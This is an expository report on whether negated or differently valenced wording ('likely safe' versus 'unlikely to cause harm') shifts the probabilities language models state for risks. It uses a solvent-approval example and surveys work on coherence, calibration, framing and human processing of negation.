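# Does Negated Wording Change the Probabilities Language Models Give for Harm and Safety?

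## What a stated probability is, and how wording can affect it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting the next word. People ask them how likely it is that a patient will die in hospital, a share price will fall, or a new product will hurt someone. The number or phrase a model writes in reply is its stated probability. A question about risk can be worded as the chance that something will do harm or the chance that it will not, and under the rules of probability the two must add up to 100%. It is unclear whether models' answers to the two wordings follow this rule.

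Suppose a factory wants to replace its degreasing solvent. A safety officer has to approve the change, and a language model has drafted a one-line assessment for her from the toxicity data. One draft calls the solvent "likely safe for workers". Another draft, from the same data, calls it "unlikely to cause harm to workers". Most readers would pass over the difference. But the officer may approve a substance only if the chance of injury is below 5%, and since neither draft contains a number, she has to supply one. If she takes "likely" to mean about 80%, the first draft leaves 20% for injury and she refuses. If she takes "unlikely" to mean about 10%, the second draft also misses the limit, but narrowly enough that she might order one more test. (These percentages are invented. Readers differ a good deal in the numbers they attach to such words.)

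The wording of the question can also affect the probability a model gives. Suppose a model answers 4% when asked "How likely is this solvent to injure a worker?" and 90% when asked "How likely is it that the solvent injures no worker?" The first answer is within the limit, but the second implies a 10% chance of injury, which exceeds it. Approval would then depend on which question the user asked.

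### Ways to get a probability from a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a number. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen recent models for the chance that a stock's return would fall in a given range, and required an answer between 0 and 1 with four decimal places.

A model can also answer with a verbal probability, a phrase such as "likely" or "very unlikely". Researchers often supply a fixed list of phrases. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated risk predictions, for instance of a severe allergic reaction to a drug, and had them pick one of seven phrases running from "virtually certain" to "exceptionally unlikely". The models were mostly consistent when given the same prompt again, but their choice of phrase did not reliably follow the size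 of the risk.

A third method looks behind the text. A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before it writes each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a question allows only two answers, a researcher can read off the probabilities of those two. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) applies this to hospital records. The prompt tells the model to answer POSITIVE if the patient will probably survive beyond 90 days and NEGATIVE otherwise, and the risk score is

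P(NEGATIVE) / (P(NEGATIVE) + P(POSITIVE)).

This ranks patients by apparent risk, but dividing by the sum does not make the score a trustworthy percentage. When the question is yes/no, a model might also agree by writing "sure" or "yeah". *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, proposes adding up the probabilities of all the expressions that mean yes.

Another way to get a probability is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this takes a lot of computation. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to predict deaths in hospital. It needed around thirty sampled answers per patient before the share predicting death was a better risk score than a single number written by the model.

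According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities to users, and Google stopped providing them as of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while several of OpenAI's GPT models still do. For many of the strongest models, outsiders can therefore study only what the model writes.

### Why the methods disagree

A token probability is the probability that a model will write a certain token next, which may differ from the probability of the event the token describes. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, told GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a fair coin and reply only with the result. Both gave "heads" a token probability above 0.99, yet in conversation the same models could explain the correct odds. These results are consistent because the token probability measures how likely the model is to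 write "heads", not how likely the coin is to land that way. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, found a similar split in older open models. When asked for the odds of a single die, these models nearly always answered correctly, but when completing a sentence about where the die landed, they leaned towards face 1.

Token probabilities also reflect choices of phrasing that are irrelevant to the question. In a logic puzzle from *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a model gave "After" a probability of 0.222 and "Now" 0.173 as the first word of a sentence, though either would have worked. The preceding text matters even more. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given to factual questions and remeasured each answer's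 token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

Reasoning before the answer can remove almost all variation in a model's token probabilities. In a study by Jang and colleagues, the open model gpt-oss-120b gave its preferred outcome token probabilities ranging from 0.5 to 1 when it answered without reasoning. When it reasoned first, the probability was at least 0.9998 for all 3,228 patients. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning texts, 71.7% of which ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", so the answer token mostly repeated a conclusion already stated.

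A different weakness of written numbers is that models favour a few round ones. In the same hospital data, with reasoning switched off, seven values made up 75.3% of gpt-oss-120b's written estimates. It wrote 55 distinct values, compared with 1,375 distinct token-based scores. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) reports that, for most models trained to follow instructions, written numbers were closer to the true frequencies than token probabilities were, but they ranked cases less well because so many tied. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a hybrid that averages over the digits a model might have written, weighting each by its token probability. This is possible because a model writes "95" as separate digits.

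Rounding limits what any test of wording can show. If a model writes 5% for most small risks, its answer will usually stay the same even when a change of phrase would have moved a finer estimate from 4% to 6%. A habit of answering 5% to one question and 95% to its opposite would also make the two answers add up to 100% without showing much about how the model estimates the risk.

Still, the written number is more than a noisy copy of the token probability. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of the open model Gemma 3 27B. They copied the activity at the position just after a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence case. The model then wrote a lower confidence, although the question and answer had not changed. The activity at that position also explained differences in written confidence that token probabilities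 could not. Hsiao found that written confidence was the more robust of the two signals on newer GPT models, at least when the task was to judge the quality of a text.

Much of this research concerns confidence, the model's estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right. When the answer is a forecast, that confidence implies a probability for the event. For example, a model that answers "No, the solvent will injure nobody" with 90% confidence has put the chance of injury at 10%. The safety officer sees only what the model writes, so evidence from token probabilities applies to her case indirectly.

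### Complement, coherence and calibration

The complement of an event is the event that it does not happen. "The solvent injures no worker" is the complement of "the solvent injures at least one worker". Exactly one of them must happen, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The complement sum is a model's stated probability of an event plus its separately stated probability of the complement. In the solvent example, this was 0.04 + 0.90 = 0.94.

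Probabilities are coherent when they agree with one another under the rules of probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined this exactly in terms of betting, and Andrews and Sarkar apply his result to language models. Each stated probability becomes the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. With the probabilities above, a ticket on injury costs 4 cents and a ticket on no injury costs 90, so a trader who buys both pays 94 cents and collects $1 whatever happens. If the complement sum is above 1, the trader profits by selling both tickets instead. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the guaranteed profit per dollar of ticket value. For an event and its complement, this is half the distance between the complement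 sum and 1, or 3 cents here.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) describes a coherence test as one that compares a model's probabilities with each other, so it can be run without knowing whether the solvent hurts anyone.

Unlike coherence, calibration can only be checked against outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if about 10% of the cases to which she gives a 10% probability occur, and likewise for every other value she uses. Suppose a consultant gives each new solvent a 1% chance of causing injury and a 99% chance of causing none. Her answers are coherent, but if 20 of the 200 solvents she assesses injure someone, she has put the risk at a tenth of its true size. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example of a coherent forecaster, one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

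Across the fifteen models in that study, the more coherent ones were usually more accurate (the rank correlation was 0.91). But the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold from the best model to the worst, while the average squared error of the forecasts ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a very incoherent model can score almost as well on accuracy as a coherent one.

If a model were calibrated under both wordings over the same set of solvents, its average probability of injury would equal the share that caused injury, and its average probability of no injury would equal the share that did not. Those shares add up to 1, so if the average complement sum is clearly different from 1, the answers to at least one of the questions must be miscalibrated. We can conclude this before any outcome is known, though we can't tell which question is affected. An average complement sum of 1 does not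 prove that the answers are calibrated.

### Small risks and log-odds

Safety decisions often depend on small probabilities, where one percentage point can be a large change. The log-odds scale reflects this. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. They are ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 at 1% and −3.89 at 2%, an increase of about 0.70. At 50% they are 0, and at 51% they are 0.04. The step from 1% to 2%, which doubles the risk, is more than seventeen times as large on this scale as the step from 50% to 51%.

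Switching to the complement only flips the sign of the log-odds, which are −3.89 for 2% and +3.89 for 98%. Log-odds therefore give a second way to compare two answers, and they can rank the seriousness of mismatches differently from the complement sum. Suppose a model states a 1% chance of injury and a 98% chance of no injury. The sum is 0.99, which looks like a rounding error, but the second answer implies a 2% chance of injury, twice the first. If the model instead answers 50% and 49%, the sum is also 0.99, but the two implied chances of injury are 50% and 51%, and hardly anyone would act differently on them.

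### Polarity, valence and the forms of negation

"Likely safe" and "unlikely to cause harm" differ in polarity and valence. Polarity is whether a statement affirms or negates something. Valence is whether the outcome it names is good (safety, success) or bad (harm, failure). Combining each polarity with each valence gives four statements about the solvent.

| | Good outcome named | Bad outcome named |
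| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative | likely to be safe | likely to cause harm |
| Negated | unlikely to be safe | unlikely to cause harm |

The officer's two drafts are in opposite corners of the table, so they differ in both polarity and valence. If a model or a reader treats them differently, the cause might be the negation or the word "harm". Only an experiment with all four cells can separate the two, and no published study appears to have used this design to ask models for probabilities of harm. Most of the available evidence comes from studies of related questions.

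An experiment can also use opposite labels for the same outcome. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, the model answers NEGATIVE when it predicts death, while the statistics count death as the positive class. This mismatch is harmless in the statistics, but the wording might affect the model's stated probability if its training text mostly pairs "positive" with good news or with a test that found something.

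Negation takes several forms. It can be a separate word, as in "not safe" or "no harm", a prefix, as in "unsafe", "unlikely" and "improbable", or a suffix, as in "harmless". It can also be part of a word's meaning without a visible marker, as when a solvent "fails" a safety test or its safety is "doubtful". Words are not always easy to classify as negative or affirmative. "Safe" looks affirmative, but a dictionary will probably define it as free from danger.

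These forms need separate tests, since a model that handles "not" well might still misinterpret "fails", and a study that only inserts "not" into sentences doesn't test "unlikely". The prefix may matter most for risk assessments. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave their models a list of seven phrases, in which every phrase for a chance clearly below one half contains "unlikely", so a model describing a small risk of a fatal allergic reaction had no affirmative phrase to choose.

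## When two statements about safety mean the same thing

The safety officer's two drafts, "likely safe for workers" and "unlikely to cause harm to workers", mean the same thing if three conditions hold. "Safe" must mean exactly that no harm occurs. The drafts must concern the same harm, workers and period. And "likely" and "unlikely" must cover mirrored ranges, so that if "likely" begins at 70%, "unlikely" ends at 30%.

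To see why this is enough, let P(H) be the probability that the solvent injures a worker. Suppose "likely" means a probability of at least t, and "unlikely" means a probability of at most u. The first draft is true when 1 − P(H) ≥ t, which is the same as P(H) ≤ 1 − t. The second is true when P(H) ≤ u. The two drafts are therefore true in the same cases if u = 1 − t. If "unlikely" ended at 20% while "likely" still began at 70%, a solvent with a 25% chance of injuring someone would be "likely safe" but not "unlikely to cause harm".

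### When "safe" means a low rate of harm

People call many things safe that occasionally hurt someone. A doctor might call a drug safe if it seriously harms fewer than 1% of patients. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new drug harms 0.1% of them, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw the trials missed and harms 30%. The drug is then 90% likely to be safe, and the probability that it harms a given patient is

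0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.0309, or 3.09%.

Both figures are right. They don't add up to 100% because one is the probability that the drug is safe and the other is the probability that a patient reacts badly to it. The complement of "the drug is safe", in the doctor's sense, is that it harms at least 1% of patients, which has a probability of 10%. A trader couldn't make a Dutch book from tickets at 90 cents and 3.09 cents, because both tickets pay if the patient reacts badly to a safe drug, and neither pays if the patient is unharmed by a dangerous one.

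You also can't work out one figure from the other. If the drug has a 90% chance of harming fewer than 1% of patients, a given patient's risk could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10.9%. At the low end, the drug harms nobody if it is safe and 1% of patients if it isn't. At the high end, it harms almost 1% if it is safe and everyone if it isn't.

The figure that matters depends on the decision. A patient will mostly care about the 3.09%. A regulator deciding for a million patients faces a 90% chance of about 1,000 injuries and a 10% chance of about 300,000, and neither outcome is close to the average of 30,900.

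### Which harm, to whom and when

Even if "safe" means "no harm", the drafts may concern different people. Suppose the solvent gives each worker a 0.1% chance of injury per year, independently of the others. In a factory with 200 workers, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%, in the first year and about 86% over ten years. Each worker's own risk over ten years is about 1%. One assessor, thinking of a typical worker, could therefore call the solvent "likely safe", and another, thinking of the whole workforce over a decade, could call it "likely to cause harm", without the two disagreeing. The same can happen if one counts headaches as harm and the other counts only injuries.

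Plurals cause a less obvious problem. "The kids are sleeping" normally means that all of them are, while "The kids aren't sleeping" normally means that none are, so neither sentence fits a room where half the children are awake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives this as one of several cases in which listeners take a negated sentence to mean more than its strict logical content. Similarly, neither "The solvent will harm the workers" nor "The solvent will not harm the workers" fits a case where it harms three workers out of 200. If a model puts the first at 2% and the second at 90%, the remaining 8% may be its estimate that the solvent will harm some workers but not all. A test of coherence should therefore ask about "at least one worker" and "no worker".

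### Where the negation falls

Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, and contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false. An event and its complement are contradictories, whereas "likely" and "unlikely" are only contraries, because an event can be neither, such as a fair coin landing heads.

"Not likely to cause harm" and "likely not to cause harm" can mean different things. If "likely" means a chance of at least 70%, the first phrase, taken literally, fits any chance of harm below 70%, including 60%, while the second fits only a chance of 30% or less. In practice, people who say "not likely to" usually mean "likely not to", a shift that linguists call neg-raising. *Neg-Raising and Polarity* reproduces a list of the English expressions that allow it, including "be likely", "be probable", "think" and "believe".

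The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the shift as an inference. When a speaker says "I don't think it will rain", the listener assumes that she has made up her mind, and so concludes that she thinks it won't. That assumption may be wrong in a risk assessment. A toxicologist with very little data might deny that a solvent is likely to cause harm because she can't tell, and a reader who assumes she has a firm view will take her denial as reassurance.

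"Certain" works differently because, as Romoli and Mandelkern note, it does not allow neg-raising. "Not certain to cause harm" therefore doesn't mean "certain not to cause harm", and is compatible with a 90% chance of injury. Readers seem to make this distinction, though they don't take "not certain" quite literally. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) asked 43 Norwegian psychology students what probability a speaker has in mind when saying it is "certain" or "not certain" that a laptop battery will last three hours. The averages were 92.1% and 48.1%. If the students had read "not certain" as "certain not", the second average should have been near 7.9% (100% minus 92.1%).

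The position of the negation also matters in reports on evidence. "There is no evidence of harm" is true of a solvent that nobody has tested, while "there is evidence of no harm" requires a test that could have detected harm. Suppose one new solvent in ten is harmful, and tests never flag a safe one. Before any test, the chance that a solvent is harmful is 10%. If a test that detects 20% of harmful solvents finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.90), or 8.2%. If a test that detects 95% of them finds nothing, it falls to 0.6%. "No evidence of harm" is accurate in all three situations, so a model needs information about the tests to justify turning that phrase into a low probability of harm.

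### Four questions about one risk

To find out whether negation itself changes a model's probabilities, a researcher has to rule out these differences in meaning. One way is to define "safe" in the prompt as "injures no worker during the first year", with "harm" as its exact opposite, and then ask for the probability that the solvent

- will cause harm,
- will not cause harm,
- will be safe,
- will not be safe.

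Each question needs its own conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 5% may simply subtract it from 100%.

The explicit definition is especially important for the last question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, listeners tend to hear "not happy" as "rather unhappy", but don't hear "not sad" as "rather happy". If "safe" works like "happy", "not safe" will suggest that the solvent is dangerous, and a model might give it a lower probability than "will cause harm" for that reason alone. The encyclopedia attributes the asymmetry to politeness, so it may be weaker for solvents than for moods.

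The table shows the answers that four faults would produce if the true chance of harm were 5%. The sizes of the last three faults are invented.

| Fault | Will cause harm | Will not cause harm | Sum | Will be safe | Will not be safe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% | 100% | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Ignoring "not" | 5% | 5% | 10% | 95% | 95% | 190% |
| Pull towards 50% | 14% | 86% | 100% | 86% | 14% | 100% |
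| Tendency to agree | 9% | 99% | 108% | 99% | 9% | 108% |
| Valence effect | 8% | 92% | 100% | 95% | 5% | 100% |

In the third row, every answer moves a fifth of the way towards 50%, as it might if the model's estimates behaved like averages of a few noisy samples. In the fourth, the model adds four points to the probability of whatever outcome the question proposes. In the last, the model answers as if the risk were 8% whenever the question contains the word "harm", because that word raises its estimate of the risk.

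The faults are easier to tell apart if we convert every answer to an implied chance of harm, which means subtracting each answer to "will not cause harm" and "will be safe" from 100%. If the model ignores "not", the two negated questions imply a 95% chance of harm and the other two imply 5%. If it tends to agree, the two questions where "yes" means harm imply 9%, and the two where "yes" means no harm imply 1%. If it has a valence effect, the two "harm" questions imply 8% and the two "safe" questions imply 5%. Each fault produces a difference in one of these three comparisons and averages out to zero in the other two.

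Two questions would not be enough to show why a sum differs from 100%. If a model overlooks "not" in one answer out of ten, its average for "will not cause harm" is 86%, which gives a complement sum of 91%. A tendency to disagree could produce the same sum. The "safe" questions distinguish the two explanations, because occasional neglect of "not" raises their sum to 109%, while a tendency to disagree would lower it to 91%. A researcher who asked only whether the solvent "will cause harm" or "will be safe" could not detect neglect of "not", since neither question contains the word. The valence effect in the table would give those two questions a sum of 103%, which could be mistaken for a mild tendency to agree.

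None of these comparisons can reveal the pull towards 50%, because all four answers imply the same 14% chance of harm. They also can't reveal general optimism if it lowers the implied risk equally under every wording. Detecting either requires data on outcomes, or a prompt for which the correct probability is already known.

### What a listener can learn from the wording

Some psychologists argue that it can be reasonable to answer equivalent questions differently, although such differences have so far counted as faults in this report. These psychologists study framing effects, in which people respond differently to logically equivalent descriptions. For example, people rate ground beef more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". Researchers traditionally saw this as irrational, since the beef is the same.

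Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, replied that logical equivalence is too weak a standard. The descriptions must also be information equivalent, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Suppose speakers are more likely to choose wording A over wording B when a background condition C holds than when it doesn't. Then, by Bayes' rule, C is more probable after a listener hears A than after she hears B.

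A speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions can tell a listener a lot. In an experiment that Sher and McKenzie report in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times out of six, 83% of those with one black side described the outcome in terms of black, compared with 36% of those with five. People preferred to name the colour that had come up more often than expected, which was black for the first die and white for the second. Suppose a listener thinks the two dice are equally probable. If she hears "black three times out of six", she should put the chance that the die has only one black side at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. If she hears "white three times out of six", she should put it at 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64),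 or 21%.

Listeners pick up such signals. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked to put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started out full. Speakers' attitudes also affect their wording. When participants read about either a brilliant research team or an incompetent one with the same record, those who read about the brilliant team were much more likely to report its success rate instead of its failure rate.

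"75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent, but Sher and McKenzie argue that a listener can still learn more from one than from the other. The listener hears the fact from a speaker, and "the speaker said 75% lean" is not equivalent to "the speaker said 25% fat". The two wordings would be equally informative if an experimenter could implant the bare fact in someone's head. In *Meaning and framing*, Fisher (2020) asks whether this kind of information belongs to the meaning of the words or only to their use. The answer matters little to the safety officer, who can learn from the wording either way.

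She might reasonably wonder why the second draft mentions harm. People typically use a negation to deny something already suggested or considered, so perhaps an earlier report linked the solvent to injuries. But this inference depends on the writer's habits. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* reports that speakers prefer to name the larger part of a whole, and a part that is growing. A writer with that habit would describe a 5% risk as a 95% chance of no injury, so a reader could infer something if the writer chose "5%" instead. In toxicology, where people routinely report rates of harm, a reader could infer very little from the same choice.

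Sensitivity to wording can be a sign of skill. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which states equality but treats boys as the standard. In two experiments with 1,593 people, those who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to conclude that the group used as the standard had more natural ability. Participants who cited the sentences as an influence on their judgment showed a weaker effect, but only when the sentence evoked a stereotype they could reject. Noticing an implication is therefore a separate step from accepting it, and a model could make a mistake at either step.

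### When this excuses a model

Information leakage can justify a model's higher risk estimate when a colleague's email calls a solvent "unlikely to cause harm" rather than "likely safe". The email gives no number, and the colleague's choice of words may reflect something they know. If the email instead gives an exact 5% chance of injury, the wording might still affect whether the model rates 5% as high for a solvent, but it is no reason to change the 5% unless the model treats the source as unreliable.

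*More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested models on simple numerical comparisons whose answer was "more", "less" or "equal", and found that comparative wording in the prompt produced systematic errors in a particular direction. These errors can't be excused as a response to the speaker's attitude, because attitude doesn't change which of two given numbers is larger.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that a framing effect is justified only if the conditions that lead speakers to choose a wording also justify the listener's reaction to it. Showing that the choice of words carries information is not enough.

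This requirement matters for the complement sum. A model that answers the two questions in separate conversations has slightly different evidence each time, because someone who asks about injury may have a reason to worry. Its answers could therefore reasonably add up to something other than 100%. In the earlier solvent example, the model gave a 4% chance of injury and a 90% chance of no injury, so the implied odds of injury were 1 to 24 after the first question and 1 to 9 after the second. For leakage to explain this difference, asking whether the solvent injures no worker would have to raise the odds of injury 2.7 times as much as the first question did. That could happen if people ask the second question mainly after an accusation, but supporting this explanation would require evidence about how people ask.

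A researcher can rule out leakage as a justification by telling the model that a coin toss decided the wording. People don't always adjust to such information. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 participants. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the wording only occasionally reduced the framing effect, whereas putting speaker and listener in competition reduced it consistently. A model whose answers still depended on the wording after being told it was random would resemble people in this respect, but leakage would no longer justify the difference in its answers.

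Leakage is a less convincing excuse when the choice is between a sure outcome and a gamble, as in the best-known framing experiments. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models choices such as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Half of the versions described the sure option by its losses, for example "400 people will die for certain". Models chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording. Leakage could justify this only if loss wording were a sign that the gamble is better, which McKenzie and colleagues consider unproven because the wording applies to both options. In a preliminary study by Sher and McKenzie, 81% of people who preferred the sure option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred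 the gamble. But participants tended to describe the gamble in terms of both lives saved and lives lost, so the study doesn't show what it means when a speaker uses loss wording for both options.

These choices can be defended in two other ways. First, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and some listeners may take it to mean "at least 200". *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* notes that adding the missing half, "and 400 people not saved", radically changes the effect. Second, a chooser may have no settled preference between certainty and risk, in which case neither choice is wrong. This second defence hardly applies to the probability of a clearly defined injury. A model's estimate may be uncertain, with 3% and 8% both plausible, but that uncertainty doesn't depend on any preference for safety.

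Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four of seven cards with further facts about the options. The cards were the same for both wordings. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points without cards to 4 with four cards, as one would expect if it had used the wording to fill in missing information. But most of the facts counted against the gamble, which alone could have moved choices under both wordings towards the sure option. GPT-4o-mini's gap was 60 points without cards and 66 with four. After reading four cards, it chose the sure option every time under gain wording and 34% of the time under loss wording, so missing information does not explain its behaviour well.

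When the model is the writer, as it is for the safety officer, the argument applies to her instead. She may reasonably infer something from its choice between "likely safe" and "unlikely to cause harm", even if that choice was arbitrary. The wording can affect what people do. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) found that models changed people's decisions in 27.58% of cases on average, with harmful changes in 2.81%. Even when the models could vary only the wording of the same information, people's decisions still departed from the rational choice across different models.

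Readers can learn to ignore such signals. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes experiments in which listeners stopped drawing the usual conclusions from a speaker's adjectives after the speaker had repeatedly used too many, used too few or misnamed objects. An officer who had seen a model alternate between the two phrases for the same solvent would have similar grounds to ignore the difference, but an officer who sees only one draft can't know whether the model uses the phrases interchangeably.

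## How people understand negation and negative probability words

Most research on negation and on words such as "unlikely" has studied people. It matters here because people read the risk assessments that models write and wrote most of the text that models learn from. It can't show how a model handles "not", and much of it measures reaction times, memory or trust rather than probabilities.

### Two accounts of "not"

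According to the two-step account of negation, a reader of "The solvent is not harmful" first imagines a harmful solvent and then rejects the idea. According to a rival account, the reader understands "not harmful" immediately, as long as the sentence is a natural thing to say.

Brain recordings gave early support to the two-step account. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) asked people to judge whether sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" were true or false. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the N400, a change in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit its context, such as the last word of "He spread the warm bread with socks". The response was larger for false sentences when they were affirmative, but for true sentences when they were negated. In both cases, the larger response came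 when the two nouns didn't match, as with "sparrow" and "vehicle". Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers understand the affirmative statement first and deal with the negation afterwards.

Reaction times fit this account. People usually take longer to judge negated sentences than affirmative ones, and longer to judge true negated sentences than false ones. If a reader of "a sparrow is not a vehicle" starts with "a sparrow is a vehicle", the mismatch with what she knows slows her down even though the full sentence is true.

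But hardly anyone would say that a sparrow is not a vehicle. People normally negate something that a listener might have believed, as in "A whale is not a fish". Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, tested whether such odd sentences had caused the earlier result. They wrote 320 sets of sentences, had thirty students rate them for truth and naturalness, and kept the 120 sets with the most natural negations and the 120 with the least natural. The natural group included "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", and the unnatural group included "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". True negated sentences averaged 3.90 out of 5 for naturalness in the first group and 1.93 in the second. The researchers then analysed recordings from 24 students who read the sentences word by word and did not have to judge them.

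In the natural group, false words produced a larger N400 than true words, with or without a negation. The response to "safe" in "scuba-diving isn't very safe" was as large as the response to "dangerous" in "scuba-diving is very dangerous". In the unnatural group, the true sentence "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" produced about as large a response as the false "Bulletproof vests aren't very safe". Nieuwland and Kuperberg attribute this to the effort of reading something true but trivial. Neither group showed the larger response to true negated sentences that the two-step account predicted.

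Researchers still disagree about whether readers apply "not" at once, partly because the experiments differ in their words, timing and tasks. In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm*, people read a sentence and saw a picture a quarter of a second later. They responded faster if the sentence had mentioned the pictured object, even when the sentence denied that the object was there. *Informative Use of Negation* lists several studies on each side, and those that found an early effect used negation where it suited the context. Readers can probably apply "not" at once when they have some reason to expect a denial.

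"The solvent is not harmful" should be fairly easy to understand, since many people expect solvents to be harmful. "The drinking water is not harmful" may be harder, because few people expect drinking water to be harmful.

### Losing the "not"

A reader can understand a negation and still misremember it. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, compared two ways people might store a sentence such as "Tom is not tidy". People might translate it into its opposite, "Tom is messy", or store the idea of tidiness with a mental tag for "not", which they could later lose.

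In the first experiment, Israeli students read a description in Hebrew and then judged whether a behaviour fitted it. After "Tom is a tidy person", they were quicker to accept behaviour that fitted ("Tom's clothes are folded neatly in his closet") than to reject behaviour that didn't. After "Tom is not a tidy person", they were quicker to reject the folded clothes than to accept forgetting where he left his car keys as fitting the description. This comparison used only correct answers, so the students had understood the negation, but they still found tidy behaviour easier to process than untidy behaviour.

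The second experiment, with 224 students, compared traits that have a ready opposite with traits that don't. In a pretest, more than 80% of people gave the same opposite for words such as "warm" and "rich". For words such as "responsible" and "adventurous", more than 80% either found no opposite or wrote "not responsible". When a negated trait had a ready opposite, the students were faster with behaviour that fitted the negation, as if they had read "cold" instead of "not warm". When it had none, the results followed the same pattern as in the first experiment.

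After a five-minute distraction, the students wrote down each description from memory, with the behaviours as cues. They forgot the negation in 38% of cases when the trait had no ready opposite, so that "not responsible" became "responsible", and in 14% of cases when it had one. Some of the students had seen negation marked by a red background instead of a word. Among those who had read the word "not", the difference was larger, with rates of 45.3% and 9.7%.

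The pair in the paper's title appears only as an illustration. "Guilty" has a clear opposite, so a juror can store "not guilty" as "innocent", and these results suggest she should remember it fairly well. She is more likely to misremember the denial of a particular act. Mayo and colleagues give the example "John did not harass the secretary", which has no affirmative equivalent and might leave people remembering that John did harass her. They suggest that a defence lawyer would do better to argue that the evidence is part of a conspiracy than that it is invalid, because a conspiracy gives the jury something to believe instead of guilt.

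Safety assessments contain both kinds of negation. "Not dangerous" has a fairly obvious opposite, "safe". "Not harmful" could become "safe" or "harmless", though Mayo and colleagues did not test "harmful". "The solvent did not damage anyone's liver" denies a particular event, and a manager who hears it may later recall only that the solvent had something to do with liver damage. "Everyone's liver tests stayed normal" gives her an affirmative statement to remember. The risk of misremembering may be smaller in English than in Hebrew, which has no prefixes like "un-" or suffixes like "-less". Mayo and colleagues note that such forms may help speakers store a negated idea as a single unit.

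Translating a negation into its opposite can also distort it. Fraenkel and Schul (2008) describe how "not hot" may come to mean neither very hot nor very cold. If "not harmful" works the same way, a writer who calls the solvent "not harmful" may mean that it irritates the skin but injures nobody. A reader who stores this as "safe" will remember a stronger claim than the writer made.

None of these experiments asked for a probability. Losing a "not" could turn a 5% chance of harm into a 95% chance, but this is mainly a risk when people recall a description later. In the second experiment, students judged about 95% of the behaviours correctly while the description was fresh. A safety officer who decides with the assessment in front of her is therefore less likely to make this mistake than a colleague who has to recall it a month later.

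### Directionality

Two verbal probabilities can express similar chances but draw a listener's attention to opposite outcomes. "There is a chance of rain" makes people think of rain, while "it is doubtful that it will rain" makes them think of a dry day. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen named this property directionality in the 1980s. "There is a chance" is a positive phrase, and "it is doubtful" is a negative one.

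In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his career, Teigen (2025) recalls how he first demonstrated this effect. He told people that one economic forecaster, A, had said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and another, B, had said it was "not quite certain". When he asked which forecaster had the higher probability in mind, two thirds chose B. He told a second group that the price had reached $20 and asked who had been more right, and two thirds chose A.

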